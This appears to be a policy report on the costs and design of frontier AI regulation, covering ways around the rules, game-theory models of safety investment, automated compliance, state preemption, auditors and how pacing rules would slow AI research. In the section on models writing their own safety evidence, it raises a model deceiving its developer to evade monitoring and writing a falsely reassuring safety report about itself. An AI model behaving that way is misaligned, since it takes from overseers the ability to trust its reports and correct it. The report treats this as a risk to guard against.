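- If a model keeps learning after release, is all its use also training?

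Two states could interpret the same threshold differently, so a model might fall under one state's law and not the other's. A developer near the threshold would choose the interpretation that kept its model below it.

Some ways of avoiding a rule are more legal than technical. Yew and colleagues sort the possible ways around the EU AI Act into three groups: staying outside its scope, using its exemptions, and getting into a category with lighter duties. A company might add a person who nominally approves a system's output, then argue that the system has too little autonomy to count as AI. The Act also exempts models developed solely for scientific research. Yew and colleagues note that a research exemption in the international whaling rules allowed Japan to kill about 330 whales a year. They found little documented avoidance of the AI Act, which was still new in 2025, so their predictions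 are based on how companies and governments have treated other rules.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would avoid most of these problems by regulating the company rather than individual models. In their illustrative version, the rules cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year, or plans to this year. The developer's duties then apply to all its frontier work, regardless of each model's size. Ball wrote the paper before he joined the White House's science and technology office, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale.

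Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. A drug that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so regulators can approve it as a product. A bank's products can become risky overnight if the bank manages its money badly, so regulators supervise the whole bank. Ball and Ramakrishnan see AI developers as closer to this second case because they keep changing their models and some of the risks have nothing to do with any one model. For example, a developer might let a foreign government steal a training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems.

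One argument against regulating the uses of AI instead of its training is that this spreads the burden over far more companies. Under a bill considered in Texas in 2025, a business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement.

A $1 billion spending trigger would have worked reasonably well in Anthropic's case. It would have exempted the company in 2023 and, if the company's spending then grew fourfold, covered it from 2024. By 2026 Anthropic was spending so far above the trigger that accounting tricks could not have exempted it.

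A company could try to divide its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan answer that courts and bank regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that this would be obvious among the five to ten American firms at the frontier. They take more seriously the objection that dangerous abilities could spread to companies that spend much less. They concede they have no good answer to this and suggest society would have to strengthen its defenses, for example by protecting critical infrastructure.

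A spending trigger can also miss a company that finds a much cheaper way to build a powerful model. The FRONTIER Act partly closes this gap by basing its lowest tier on compute alone. Anthropic's June framework would apply only to large companies (Quartz, 2026), so it would exempt a small company's cheap but dangerous model.

### How a weak rule can make products less safe

The companies that build models and the companies that adapt them share the work of making products safe, so a rule can shift that work from one to the other. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) used a game-theoretic model to show that this shift can leave the final product less safe.

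The game has two players, a developer that builds a general model and a specialist that adapts it for customers such as hospitals. They agree on how to split the revenue. The developer makes the model safe to some level, and the specialist can then make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product. Each player pays for its own safety improvement, at a cost that grows with the square of the improvement.

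In the example Laufer and colleagues use, each unit of final safety earns one unit of revenue, and an improvement of *x* costs *x*². Suppose for simplicity that the two players split revenue equally. Without a rule, each player earns half a unit for every unit of safety it adds, so it stops at 0.25, beyond which more safety would cost it more than it earns. The finished product has a safety level of 0.5.

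Suppose a regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.49. The developer does nothing, because it realizes the specialist will have to reach 0.49 anyway. The specialist does all the work and barely breaks even, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

| | No rule | Specialist must reach 0.49 | Developer must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 |
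|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's improvement | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Specialist's improvement | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Final safety | 0.5 | 0.49 | 1 |
| Developer's profit | 0.19 | 0.245 | 0.25 |
| Specialist's profit | 0.19 | 0.005 | 0.25 |

A weaker rule can do more harm. If the specialist only had to reach 0.38, safety would fall to 0.38, almost a quarter lower than with no rule. If the requirement were below 0.375, the developer would earn more by doing its share, so the rule would have no effect. A requirement of 0.5 or more could not lower safety. Laufer and colleagues proved that, in games of this kind, some weak rule always backfires when both players receive part of the revenue.

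The last column shows that a rule on both players can double safety and raise both profits. The players would not reach this outcome by themselves, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would earn more by adding 0.25 than the 0.5 it had promised, and the developer would expect this. A law makes the promise credible, so companies have an honest reason to ask for regulation, and their asking for it is not proof of regulatory capture.

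The result depends on how companies respond to each other. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a game in which one provider sells access to a model to several competing firms, and finds no backfiring. In this game, accidents cost the firms money, and more safety training makes accidents rarer. The provider chooses how much safety training to do and negotiates an access fee with each firm. Each firm then decides how much training to add before competing for customers.

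Each firm in Tsoy's game adds whatever is needed to bring the provider's contribution up to the firm's own target. If the target is 100 units and the provider supplies the equivalent of 60, the firm adds 40. A rule requiring 80 changes nothing, because the firm would reach 100 anyway. A rule requiring 120 makes the firm add another 20, unless the provider does more. In the other game, the specialist adds the same amount whatever the developer does, unless a law forces it to make up any shortfall. Such a law therefore gives the developer a new chance to cut back.

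Tsoy found that the provider may do too little safety work, because its work benefits every firm but it recovers only part of that benefit through fees. Requiring the provider to do a minimum amount raises its investment without reducing the total. If the minimum is too strict, the provider may leave the market.

Nobody has tested either game against data, and neither handles catastrophic risk well. Tsoy excludes it, and in the game by Laufer and colleagues safety matters only because customers pay for it. But a frontier model that helped someone attack a power grid would mostly harm people who had never bought the model. Still, both games support placing at least some duties on the developer, as the frontier laws do. The backfiring result applies mainly to laws that bind only the businesses that use AI.

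### Moving abroad or withholding a model

A developer cannot escape the EU AI Act by moving its laboratory. The Act covers companies based elsewhere if they put a model on the European market, and can also cover AI systems whose output is used in the EU. To escape it, a developer would have to give up its European customers, which Yew and colleagues call distancing a model from the market.

Direct compliance costs would rarely justify a large developer's decision to withhold a model from a region or release it there later. A region that supplied 10% of Anthropic's sales would bring in about $6.8 billion a year at the third-quarter rate. After serving costs, partner fees and marketing, that would leave about $4.5 billion, or 25 times the higher estimate of compliance costs for the whole company. A large fine, a long wait or a small number of customers in the region would be a stronger reason.

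Governments have less power when a test is voluntary. According to Mondaq, Anthropic did not submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing before release, the first time a developer had skipped this step for a major model. British rules did not require the test for sale there, so Anthropic could skip it without losing customers.

Rules on training are different. A waiting period or a ban would bind a company through its offices, staff and data centers, so the company might gain by moving them. But it would still need chips, and the United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run frontier systems, according to *Sovereign by necessity?*. A developer that left the United States and did not want to work in China would have to compete with everyone else for the remaining tenth. Other governments may not offer a refuge either. In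 September the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said she would invite the main labs to discuss how the EU could support their efforts to slow down.

### How close is China?

American rules would not bind a Chinese company that trained its models in China, and Sacks thinks the country is very unlikely to join a global agreement. How much this matters depends on how far behind Chinese developers are.

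The best direct comparison covers hacking. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and British and American government testers measured it against the leading American models. The results appear in *Sovereign by necessity?*:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Known browser flaws fully exploited, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
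| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 for the strongest |

The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, so ordinary users would have seen a smaller gap.

Progress on a similar test gives a rough estimate of the time gap. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported that the best public model of early 2026 completed nearly six times as many steps of a simulated attack as the best model 18 months earlier. At that rate, going from 17 steps to 28.5 would take about five months. The real gap is probably longer, because the American models were already close to the maximum of 32 steps and the browser test showed a much wider difference.

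The AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up with a leader that stopped completely. It is plausible that this is longer than five months, since copying a leader is usually easier than getting past it. Amodei's proposed waiting period is shorter than both figures and would not stop the leader completely.

China's shortage of advanced chips helps preserve the American lead, but the shortage depends on export controls that may not stop all smuggling. Lau and colleagues report that Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore and a major Nvidia customer, faces allegations that it helped supply restricted chips to China. In November, members of both parties in Congress pushed for stricter controls in the annual defense bill. Tighter controls would give American developers more time to spend on safety but would also give China more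 reason to build its own chips.

Chinese developers can also reach American customers without selling them access. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights, which would let anyone with enough chips run the model without the company's involvement. A regulator can order a company to withdraw a service but can't recall downloaded copies of a model. If American rules made domestic models much slower to arrive or more expensive, some customers would switch to models like Kimi K3. In the government tests, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

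## Can compliance be made cheaper without weakening the rules?

AI could make paperwork and routine testing much cheaper, but the largest developers would save little, because that work probably costs them less than 1% of their research spending. Delay costs them more. Shortening it safely depends mostly on having enough qualified people to check the models, and it is not yet clear that there will be enough.

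### Letting AI do the work

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a 2026 paper from the Institute for Law & AI, makes the case for automation. Its two writers usually disagree about how strictly to regulate AI, but they agree that AI agents will make many rules cheaper to follow. Agents could take over much of three kinds of work:

- **Documents.** Agents could follow changes in the law, turn them into company procedures, file reports and answer regulators' questions.
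- **Routine tests.** They could run standard safety tests and attack a model to find its weaknesses.
- **Monitoring.** They could watch for safety incidents and for attempts to steal the weights.

Other work would stay expensive. An agent can't guard a data center or shorten a waiting period. The paper's example of a waiting period is a six-month "adaptation buffer", during which a developer may not distribute the weights of its most advanced models. Some tests need human testers, and new risks need human judgment because standard tests cover only dangers that somebody has already described.

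In the higher of the two illustrative cases for a large developer, evaluation staff and documents account for $54 million of the $182 million annual cost. If AI did all of that work for free, Anthropic would save less than 0.3% of its research and development spending. The time saved could matter more. The Future Society assumed that a team of five would need more than five months to evaluate a very large model. If AI agents could do the same tests in two weeks, a developer that had to finish them before release would gain over four months of sales. The agents would need chips, though, and diverting compute to them would offset some of the saving.

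### Rules that wait for the tools

Automation makes compliance cheaper only if the tools are available before the rule takes effect. The Institute for Law & AI's paper therefore proposes an "automatability trigger", a clause that delays a rule until AI can do most of the compliance work at a set price.

Its example is a law against exporting the weights of certain models without permission. The law would cover a model that cost more than $10 million in compute and made an untrained person 50% more likely to succeed in engineering a pathogen, or halved the cost of doing so. Checking for this now takes human experts, which a smaller company may not be able to afford. The law would take effect a month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed that:

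- wrongly flagged no more than 1% of safe models and missed no more than 1% of dangerous ones
- cost at most $10,000 per model and was available to every company on fair terms
- produced a summary that a person could easily check

A compute threshold restricts a rule to companies that can afford to comply, and a trigger limits the cost of complying. A $10,000 test would add only 0.1% to the cost of a $10 million model.

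The paper concedes that models might gain dangerous abilities before the tools are ready, leaving the public unprotected. Measuring the tools' accuracy would also be hard. To be 95% sure that a test misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, the government would have to try it on about 300 of them without a miss. Probably far fewer than 300 models are known to be that dangerous, and building them for the purpose would be risky.

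According to the paper, a trigger is likely to encourage companies to build compliance tools, because it guarantees a market for them. But the companies best able to build the tools may be covered by the rule, and they could delay it by not building them. Setting a date after which the rule applies anyway would remove that incentive. Triggers make most sense for rules that cover many smaller companies, because the largest developers can already afford the tests.

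### When a developer's models write its safety evidence

Marino and Lane describe how a fully automated compliance system could work. An "Inspector" program checks an AI system against the law and reports any faults to a "Mechanic" program, which might retrain the model or correct its documents. The process repeats until the Inspector finds no faults.

Marino and Lane consider passing a system that breaks the rules the worst error, because nobody then fixes the system. The Inspector can make this error just because it is missing some information. Checking information from an untrusted source without seeing the underlying data or model is still an open problem.

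Another weakness is that the loop stops once the Inspector's checks pass, so the Mechanic may fix only what the Inspector measures and leave the real problem unsolved. This is more likely if one developer built both programs, since both may miss the same problems.

A model could also mislead its own developer. The critical safety incidents listed in the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A model capable of that could also write a falsely reassuring safety report about itself or its successor.

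The same bill might not penalize a developer for a false statement its model wrote in the report published with a new model. The bill forbids a developer to "knowingly" make an inaccurate statement in that report, and staff who never checked the text might not know it was wrong. The largest developers face a stricter rule for the report they must send the government after each verifier's assessment. They could face a fine for a material misstatement in that report, whether or not they knew about it.

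Letting agents draft the documents seems fairly safe if a named employee has to vouch for them. Test results need more protection. An outside auditor could rerun a sample of the tests using another company's model and questions the auditor chooses. That would reduce the saving but give a regulator much better reason to trust the results.

### One national standard

Industry groups want Congress to replace state AI laws with a single standard, which would cut direct costs by removing duplicate reports and audits. In November 2025 the trade group CCIA estimated that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast, about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. The estimate covers all state AI laws, so it provides little information about frontier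 developers.

A single standard would probably save each frontier developer only a few million dollars a year, because the state laws are so similar. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the laws share the same core duties: to write and publish a safety plan, and to assess and reduce risks. Where they differ, a developer can usually follow the strictest. For example, New York's usual deadline for incident reports is the shortest, so a report that meets it should also be on time in California and Illinois. In the higher illustrative case, documents and reporting cost $4 million a year. If each of the three states required a separate full set, a single standard would save about $8 million a year.

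Some state laws do conflict. Keith reported that CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they could use to do it. The July text of the FRONTIER Act would not solve that problem because it would leave state rules on age verification in place.

The main objection is that preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, would weaken protection. An earlier House draft would have frozen state AI laws for three years. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). One of them was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican who said in December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" and whose own frontier AI bill had died after the White House opposed it.

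The ban on new state duties in the July text of the FRONTIER Act has no time limit. The federal duties would eventually be at least as strict as California's and New York's in most respects. However, the bill does not delay the start of its ban on state rules, and it gives large developers a year to publish a safety plan and get an audit. California law now requires developers to follow a safety plan, and they could spend most of a year without that legal duty.

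Representative Trahan's November outline would make the federal law a minimum instead, leaving stricter state laws in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) asks who would decide whether a state law is "more protective". It isn't obvious whether a law is more protective if it has a shorter reporting deadline but a narrower definition of an incident.

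A federal minimum that states can exceed would save developers less than a single national standard, but for frontier developers the difference is a few million dollars, which seems a small price for letting states respond to new risks. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, suggests that Congress copy the strongest state protections into federal law. Developers that complied with it would then also satisfy state laws, which would preserve most of the saving.

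Congress could also strengthen the bill by protecting whistleblowers, which CSIS describes as a widely accepted, low-cost way to get early warning of problems. The July bill gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation. ARI, an advocacy group that campaigns for AI safeguards, criticized this omission in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

### Recognizing checks across the Atlantic

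Under mutual recognition, the EU and the United States would accept each other's reviews, so a developer would not have to repeat the same test. This would cut direct costs, and it would also cut delay if either side ever required approval before release. The CSIS comparison shows how much the two sides have in common, though CSIS does not propose mutual recognition.

| | EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | American state laws |
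|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the main duties | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Risks covered by both | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control | The same |
| Risks covered by one side | Large-scale manipulation, harm to fundamental rights | Serious crimes that a model commits with little human control |
| Harm that counts | As little as one death or a serious cybersecurity breach | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
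| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours or 15 days |

A test of whether a model helps people make biological weapons could count toward both sets of rules, but a developer would still need to give European regulators extra evidence on manipulation and fundamental rights.

Recognizing another jurisdiction's compliance checks could weaken the rules if those checks were much lighter. The EU requires developers to test their models, while California mostly requires them to publish what they did. If the Commission accepted a California filing in place of its own requirements, a developer could avoid some of the testing. American regulators could more safely accept European evidence. The FRONTIER Act would already allow some of this, because it asks developers to explain how their safety plans use widely accepted international practices.

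### Deadlines and money for reviewers

Deadlines reduce the cost of delay, especially the part that comes from not knowing how long a review will take. For example, the Institute for Law & AI's paper cites a 2014 government report that put the average federal environmental impact statement at 1,675 days, more than four and a half years, and its cost at $250,000 to $2 million. For a large project, the delay probably costs far more than the document. Congress passed a bill on December 1, 2026 that sets deadlines for these reviews and limits court challenges, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Congress Passes Landmark Permitting Reform Bill* (2026).

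The effect of a review deadline depends on what happens when the reviewer misses it. If the product goes ahead automatically, an overloaded agency will let some products through unchecked, but if the company has to keep waiting, the deadline may achieve little. The FRONTIER Act takes the first approach for provisional emergency orders, which lapse after 45 days at most. When a review is overdue, a possible compromise would be a limited release to selected customers, like the one Anthropic chose for Mythos.

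Reviewers also need enough staff to meet a deadline. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July bill would give a new Commerce Department office 180 days to write several sets of rules but would not authorize any money for the office. The earlier House draft would have authorized $100 million a year for three years and let the government pay technical experts above its normal scale.

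Fees could fill the gap, but the July bill allows them only to cover the cost of registering developers. If the roughly five companies in its top tier shared a $100 million budget, each would pay about $20 million a year. An average day of the illustrative six-week delay would cost Anthropic about the same, so the fee would pay for itself if it shortened a required wait by a day or two. Money alone may not be enough, since fees sped up drug reviews but apparently not device reviews. An agency that relies on five companies for its budget may also hesitate to offend them. Taxpayer funding would avoid that problem, but Congress could cut it.

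### Will there be enough auditors?

The FRONTIER Act would rely on private auditors for most of the checking, including the licensed verifiers that its top tier would have to hire. Fathom, a nonprofit that has promoted this model, argues that verifiers should compete with one another and should lose their licenses if their work fails. King adds in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that licensing verifiers avoids writing detailed technical standards into law.

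Competition among verifiers could weaken oversight if developers choose the most lenient one. The bill tries to prevent this by banning pay that depends on a yearly auditor's findings and by requiring verifiers to show they are independent of the AI industry. But a verifier with only a few possible clients would lose a large share of its income if one of them left. The bill would also protect verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, which should attract more verifiers but would remove a reason to be careful. Medical devices seemed to become safer when their makers lost a similar defense in court.

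A shortage of verifiers would weaken these safeguards further. The government would hesitate to revoke a license if that left a developer without a verifier. Developers might also escape checks altogether. CSIS notes that the EU's voluntary Code of Practice lets a company skip outside evaluation when it can't find adequate experts.

The bill's timetable could make a shortage worse. The one-year countdown would start when the first verifier with room for a client is licensed, so licensing one small firm could start it for all five or so companies, even if that firm could serve only one. Verifiers could subcontract specialized work, which would help, but they would remain responsible for the results.

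The bill would have the Government Accountability Office report to Congress each year on how many licensed verifiers there are, whether they can meet demand, what keeps others from entering the market, and how independent the verifiers are of the AI industry. Congress could then fund training or change the licensing rules.

The first report would be due within a year of enactment. If the government issued the first license as soon as its 180 days to write the rules ended, companies would need a verifier about six months after that report. Congress would have little time to respond to a reported shortage of verifiers, and the bill would not postpone the duty to use one. Tying the start date to the number of verifiers able to take clients would fix this, but it would give developers a reason to hope the verifier market stayed small.

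## How far would these rules slow the development of large models?

The laws now in force probably slow the largest developers by less than 1%, because publishing plans and hosting auditors takes very little compute. Making a developer wait 60 to 90 days before a new model can work on its successor might slow the developer's research by about a tenth if AI already speeds up that research a lot, and by almost nothing if it doesn't. Only rules that limit research itself would slow development by half or more, and so far these are just proposals. All of these estimates rely on a simple formula with assumed values.

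### Proposals to slow research directly

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support work on ways to pace automated AI development. The letter left open what pacing would involve. A week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered four options:

1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models. Companies would have to use all their compute to serve customers, which would leave none for training.
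2. Minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. This would leave 5% for capability research.
3. A lag on the models that help with AI research. Developers could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. A monthly limit on each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, for example 1%, as judged by outside assessors.

The pause would be a stopgap. The government would then adopt either the minimum shares or the lag, and move to the risk limit once there were assessors able to enforce it.

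The minimum shares would be hard to enforce because auditors can't easily tell safety research from capability research. The AI Futures Project proposes requiring developers to publish the code and results from their safety share, so a company that used the share for capability research would have to give that research to its rivals. However, a developer might keep its best algorithms out of its safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. Developers would also have to agree not to train on their customers' data, since otherwise they could use the customer share to improve their models.

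The AI Futures Project is confident that strict pacing would be worthwhile once AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. Until then, it recommends trials, such as a safety minimum of 5% to 20%.

In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, from the Washington think tank IFP, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) propose that officials identify which kinds of automated research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Nothing would change until a developer crossed a threshold. The government would then give developers incentives to move compute and staff from that research to serving customers, new applications or safety work. Fist and colleagues don't say where the thresholds should be, so nobody can yet calculate how much this proposal would slow development.

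They argue that paced research could still improve AI much faster than today. According to Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Dean Ball, who signed the July letter, said he had in mind a temporary slowdown that would leave progress much faster than it is now. For both, pacing means going slower than developers otherwise would, which may still be faster than today.

### A formula for the pace of progress

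Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, turned the AI Futures Project's options into equations. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes the pace of capability research like this:

*pace = φ(F) × (x × K)^ε*

- *F* is the capability of the developer's best model, on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0, AI can fully automate software engineering. At 1, it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The pace is how much *F* rises in a month.
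- *φ(F)* (phi) is research productivity, or how much progress a given amount of compute produces when a model of capability *F* helps with the research. It rises tenfold between 0 and 1.
- *x* is the share of compute that goes to capability research. At full speed it is 50%, with 5% for safety research and 45% for customers.
- *K* is the developer's total compute, which doubles every six months.
- *ε* (epsilon) measures how strongly the pace responds to research compute. Gan sets it to one half, which means taking the square root, so four times as much research compute makes research twice as fast.

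At full speed, going from 0 to 1 takes 18 months. Compute grows eightfold in that time, which makes research 2.8 times as fast. Better models multiply that speed by ten, so research ends up 28 times as fast as at the start.

The 18-month figure is the AI Futures Project's estimate, and Gan chose most of the other settings for illustration. The growth rate of compute is the best-supported setting, since it is close to the 4.1-fold annual growth that Kumar and Manning projected for the industry.

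### What three rules would do to the pace

Suppose a rule halved the share of compute that goes to capability research, from 50% to 25%. Assuming research speed scales with the square root of compute, research would run at 71% of its full speed. The developer loses less than half its pace because it can drop its least useful experiments first. A companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), calculated that the 18-month scenario would take 4.1 months longer.

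The AI Futures Project's minimum shares would cut the research share of compute from 50% to 5%. If research speed scales with the square root of compute, this tenfold cut would slow research to 32% of full speed, and the scenario would take about 33 months instead of 18. Some safety research also makes models more capable, and the AI Futures Project assumes that this would help as much as another 5% of compute. Research would then run at 45% of full speed, and the scenario would take about 28 months.

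Anthropic would lose more than Gan's typical developer, because about two thirds of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. Cutting that share to 5% would slow it to about 28% of its current pace and make large training runs much harder. At its third-quarter rate of compute spending, 5% is about $165 million a month. A $1 billion run would take up that whole share for six months, compared with two weeks at a two-thirds share.

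On its own, a rule reserving a minimum share of compute for safety research slows development only if that compute comes from capability research. With a 20% minimum, Gan's developer would need to find another 15% of its compute. Development would continue at the same pace if that compute came from serving customers, but would slow to 84% of that pace if it came from capability research.

The lag slows research through *φ* instead of compute. Because research speeds up tenfold over the scale, a research model that is 0.1 behind the newest one gives 10^-0.1, or 79%, of the full pace. Such a model is about 13 months old at the start of Gan's scenario but only ten days old at the end, because capability is rising faster by then.

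A fixed lag of nine months would slow research only slightly at first and then much more. In Gan's scenario, research would start at 83% of the pace the newest model would allow and end at about 23%, and the whole scenario would take about seven and a half months longer. The AI Futures Project's modeling shows the same pattern. Compared with the minimum shares, the lag allows faster progress at low capability and slower progress at high capability, where the AI Futures Project thinks going slowly matters most.

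The results for compute depend heavily on *ε*. The table shows the pace as a percentage of full speed for Gan's value of *ε* and for lower and higher values.

| Rule | *ε* = 0.3 | *ε* = 0.5 (Gan) | *ε* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the usual research share | 81% | 71% | 57% |
| 5% of compute for research instead of 50% | 50% | 32% | 16% |
| Research model 0.1 behind | 79% | 79% | 79% |

Even the 5% share would allow fast progress by today's standards. With Gan's settings, research at 32% of full speed at the end of the scenario would be about nine times as fast as full-speed research at the start.

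The delay from a monthly risk limit is the hardest to predict, because a developer can advance only as fast as its safety research makes the next step safe enough. Gan set a limit of about 1.6% a month per company, which would delay progress by up to 12 months. If safety research were half as productive as the model assumes, the same limit would delay progress by 25 months, and if it were a quarter as productive, by 52 months.

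### Why a developer can make up lost time

A developer that starts late also has more chips when it starts. Gan calls the resulting equation the replay identity:

*x₀e^(−Gτ) × K(τ + u) = x₀ × K(u)*

Here *x₀* is the usual research share, *G* is the growth rate of compute, *τ* is how many months late the developer starts, and *u* is the number of months since it started. The left side is the late developer's research compute, and the right side is that of a developer that started on time.

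Suppose a developer has 100 units of compute, doubles that every six months, and uses half for capability research. If it starts that research a year late, it has 400 units and needs only an eighth of them to match the original 50. Six months later it has 800 units, and an eighth is 100, the same amount a developer that started on time used after its first six months. The late developer can therefore follow the same path one year behind with a quarter of the usual research share, and use the rest for customers or safety.

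Gan's developer could also return to its usual 50% share after a stop and make up some of the lost time. If it stopped all capability research for the first 12 months, it would then finish about five months late instead of 12. A three-month stop at the start would delay the finish by only about one month. The same stop in month 15 would delay it by about 2.6 months, because little time would be left to catch up.

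Catching up depends on compute continuing to grow. Without growth, halving the research share would delay Gan's developer by 7.5 months instead of 4.1. Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever the rule, but a developer with less use for chips might order fewer. Local restrictions on data centers could also slow growth, which would make every other delay harder to recover from.

A pause may fail to serve its purpose if AI development catches up quickly afterward. The AI Futures Project warns that compute left unused under an international agreement could allow a burst of very fast progress once the agreement ended.

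### Disclosure, audits and a standing wait

Publishing a safety plan uses almost no compute, and audits and tests use little. The higher estimate of a large developer's compliance costs included $20 million a year of compute for testing. That is about 0.2% of what Anthropic was spending on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, so it would slow research by less than 0.1%. If the entire $182 million in the higher estimate came out of research compute, research would slow by about 0.8%, or roughly three days over Gan's 18 months. Tests before release might make customers wait longer, but researchers could keep using the model unless the rule also covered internal use.

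Monitoring could take more compute. OpenAI's new system adds about 20% to the compute used by the activity it monitors. If a law required the same for everything a research team ran, the team could do only 83% as much with its chips, and its pace would fall to 91% of its current level. That slowdown is an upper limit, because much research compute goes to training, which needs a different kind of monitoring than agents do.

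Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days works like a short version of the AI Futures Project's lag. In Gan's scenario, a permanent lag of two months would add about 2.6 months to the 18 months, and a lag of three months would add about 3.5. The delay is longer than the lag because the developer uses an older model to help build each new one, so the losses accumulate. A single three-month stop at the start delays the developer much less, because it can use its best model again as soon as the stop ends.

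### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

Gan's scenario begins with AI that fully automates software engineering, which developers don't yet have. How much a wait would slow development today depends on how much current models speed up research, and the evidence from Anthropic and Google conflicts.

Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes a METR study of Anthropic's internal data from mid-August to late October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test scores into one number, showed a speed-up of 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. It attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, though with a lot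 of uncertainty, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

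Staff opinions add little. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which METR considered very weak evidence. One person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticized a staff survey for its sample size and noted that well-calibrated answers are hard to get. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the November findings but said it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the company's research (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

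When Fist and colleagues checked Epoch AI's index in August, the public data had not shown a speed-up. One likely reason is that Epoch AI can test only models it has access to. Anthropic had previously estimated its speed-up at 1.7 times. METR's figure is higher, partly because it includes models that Anthropic had not released.

AI writes over 75% of the production code at Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, and the share of code changes made mostly by AI rose from about 44% in April to 91% in September, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Yet *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for a model it released in October, found no significant speed-up in the lab's progress. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above that trend, which Google attributed to more compute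 and organizational investment.

In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, nevertheless said that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Something may have changed since the October report, because Google released four Gemini 4 models between October 13 and November 18, but more frequent releases don't necessarily mean faster improvement. The October finding deserves more weight for the period it covers because it is based on a measurement.

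Anthropic's and Google's experiences suggest that the amount of code AI writes is a poor guide to how much it speeds up research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's products and systems. Google's share is similar, but only Anthropic has a large measured speed-up. Writing code faster helps less if researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments, or if people still have to guide the work. About 88% of Google's code changes needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Fist and colleagues give compute shortages and diminishing returns as reasons why even fully automated research might only keep progress on its current trend.

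If Google's October account is typical, a wait or a lag would slow a developer very little, because its older models would be almost as useful for research. The AI Futures Project sees this as an advantage of the lag, since people who doubt that AI will greatly speed up research should expect the rule to have little effect. Limits on research compute would still slow a developer, and Google's explanation of Argon's score suggests that compute matters a lot.

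If Anthropic's experience is typical, the wait would slow research modestly. If we assume 80% of METR's estimated speed-up, AI makes Anthropic's research about 1.7 times as fast. If that advantage built up evenly over a year, research would run about 9% slower with a model two months older and about 13% slower with one three months older.

Releasing big upgrades less often would not reduce the loss. If a developer facing a 90-day wait made one large jump every six months instead of improving steadily, it would spend only half its time waiting, but each month of waiting would set it back about twice as much. Splitting a jump into upgrades too small to trigger the wait would help, unless the regulator compared each model with the one that researchers were using 90 days earlier.

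## Are the safety gains worth slower development?

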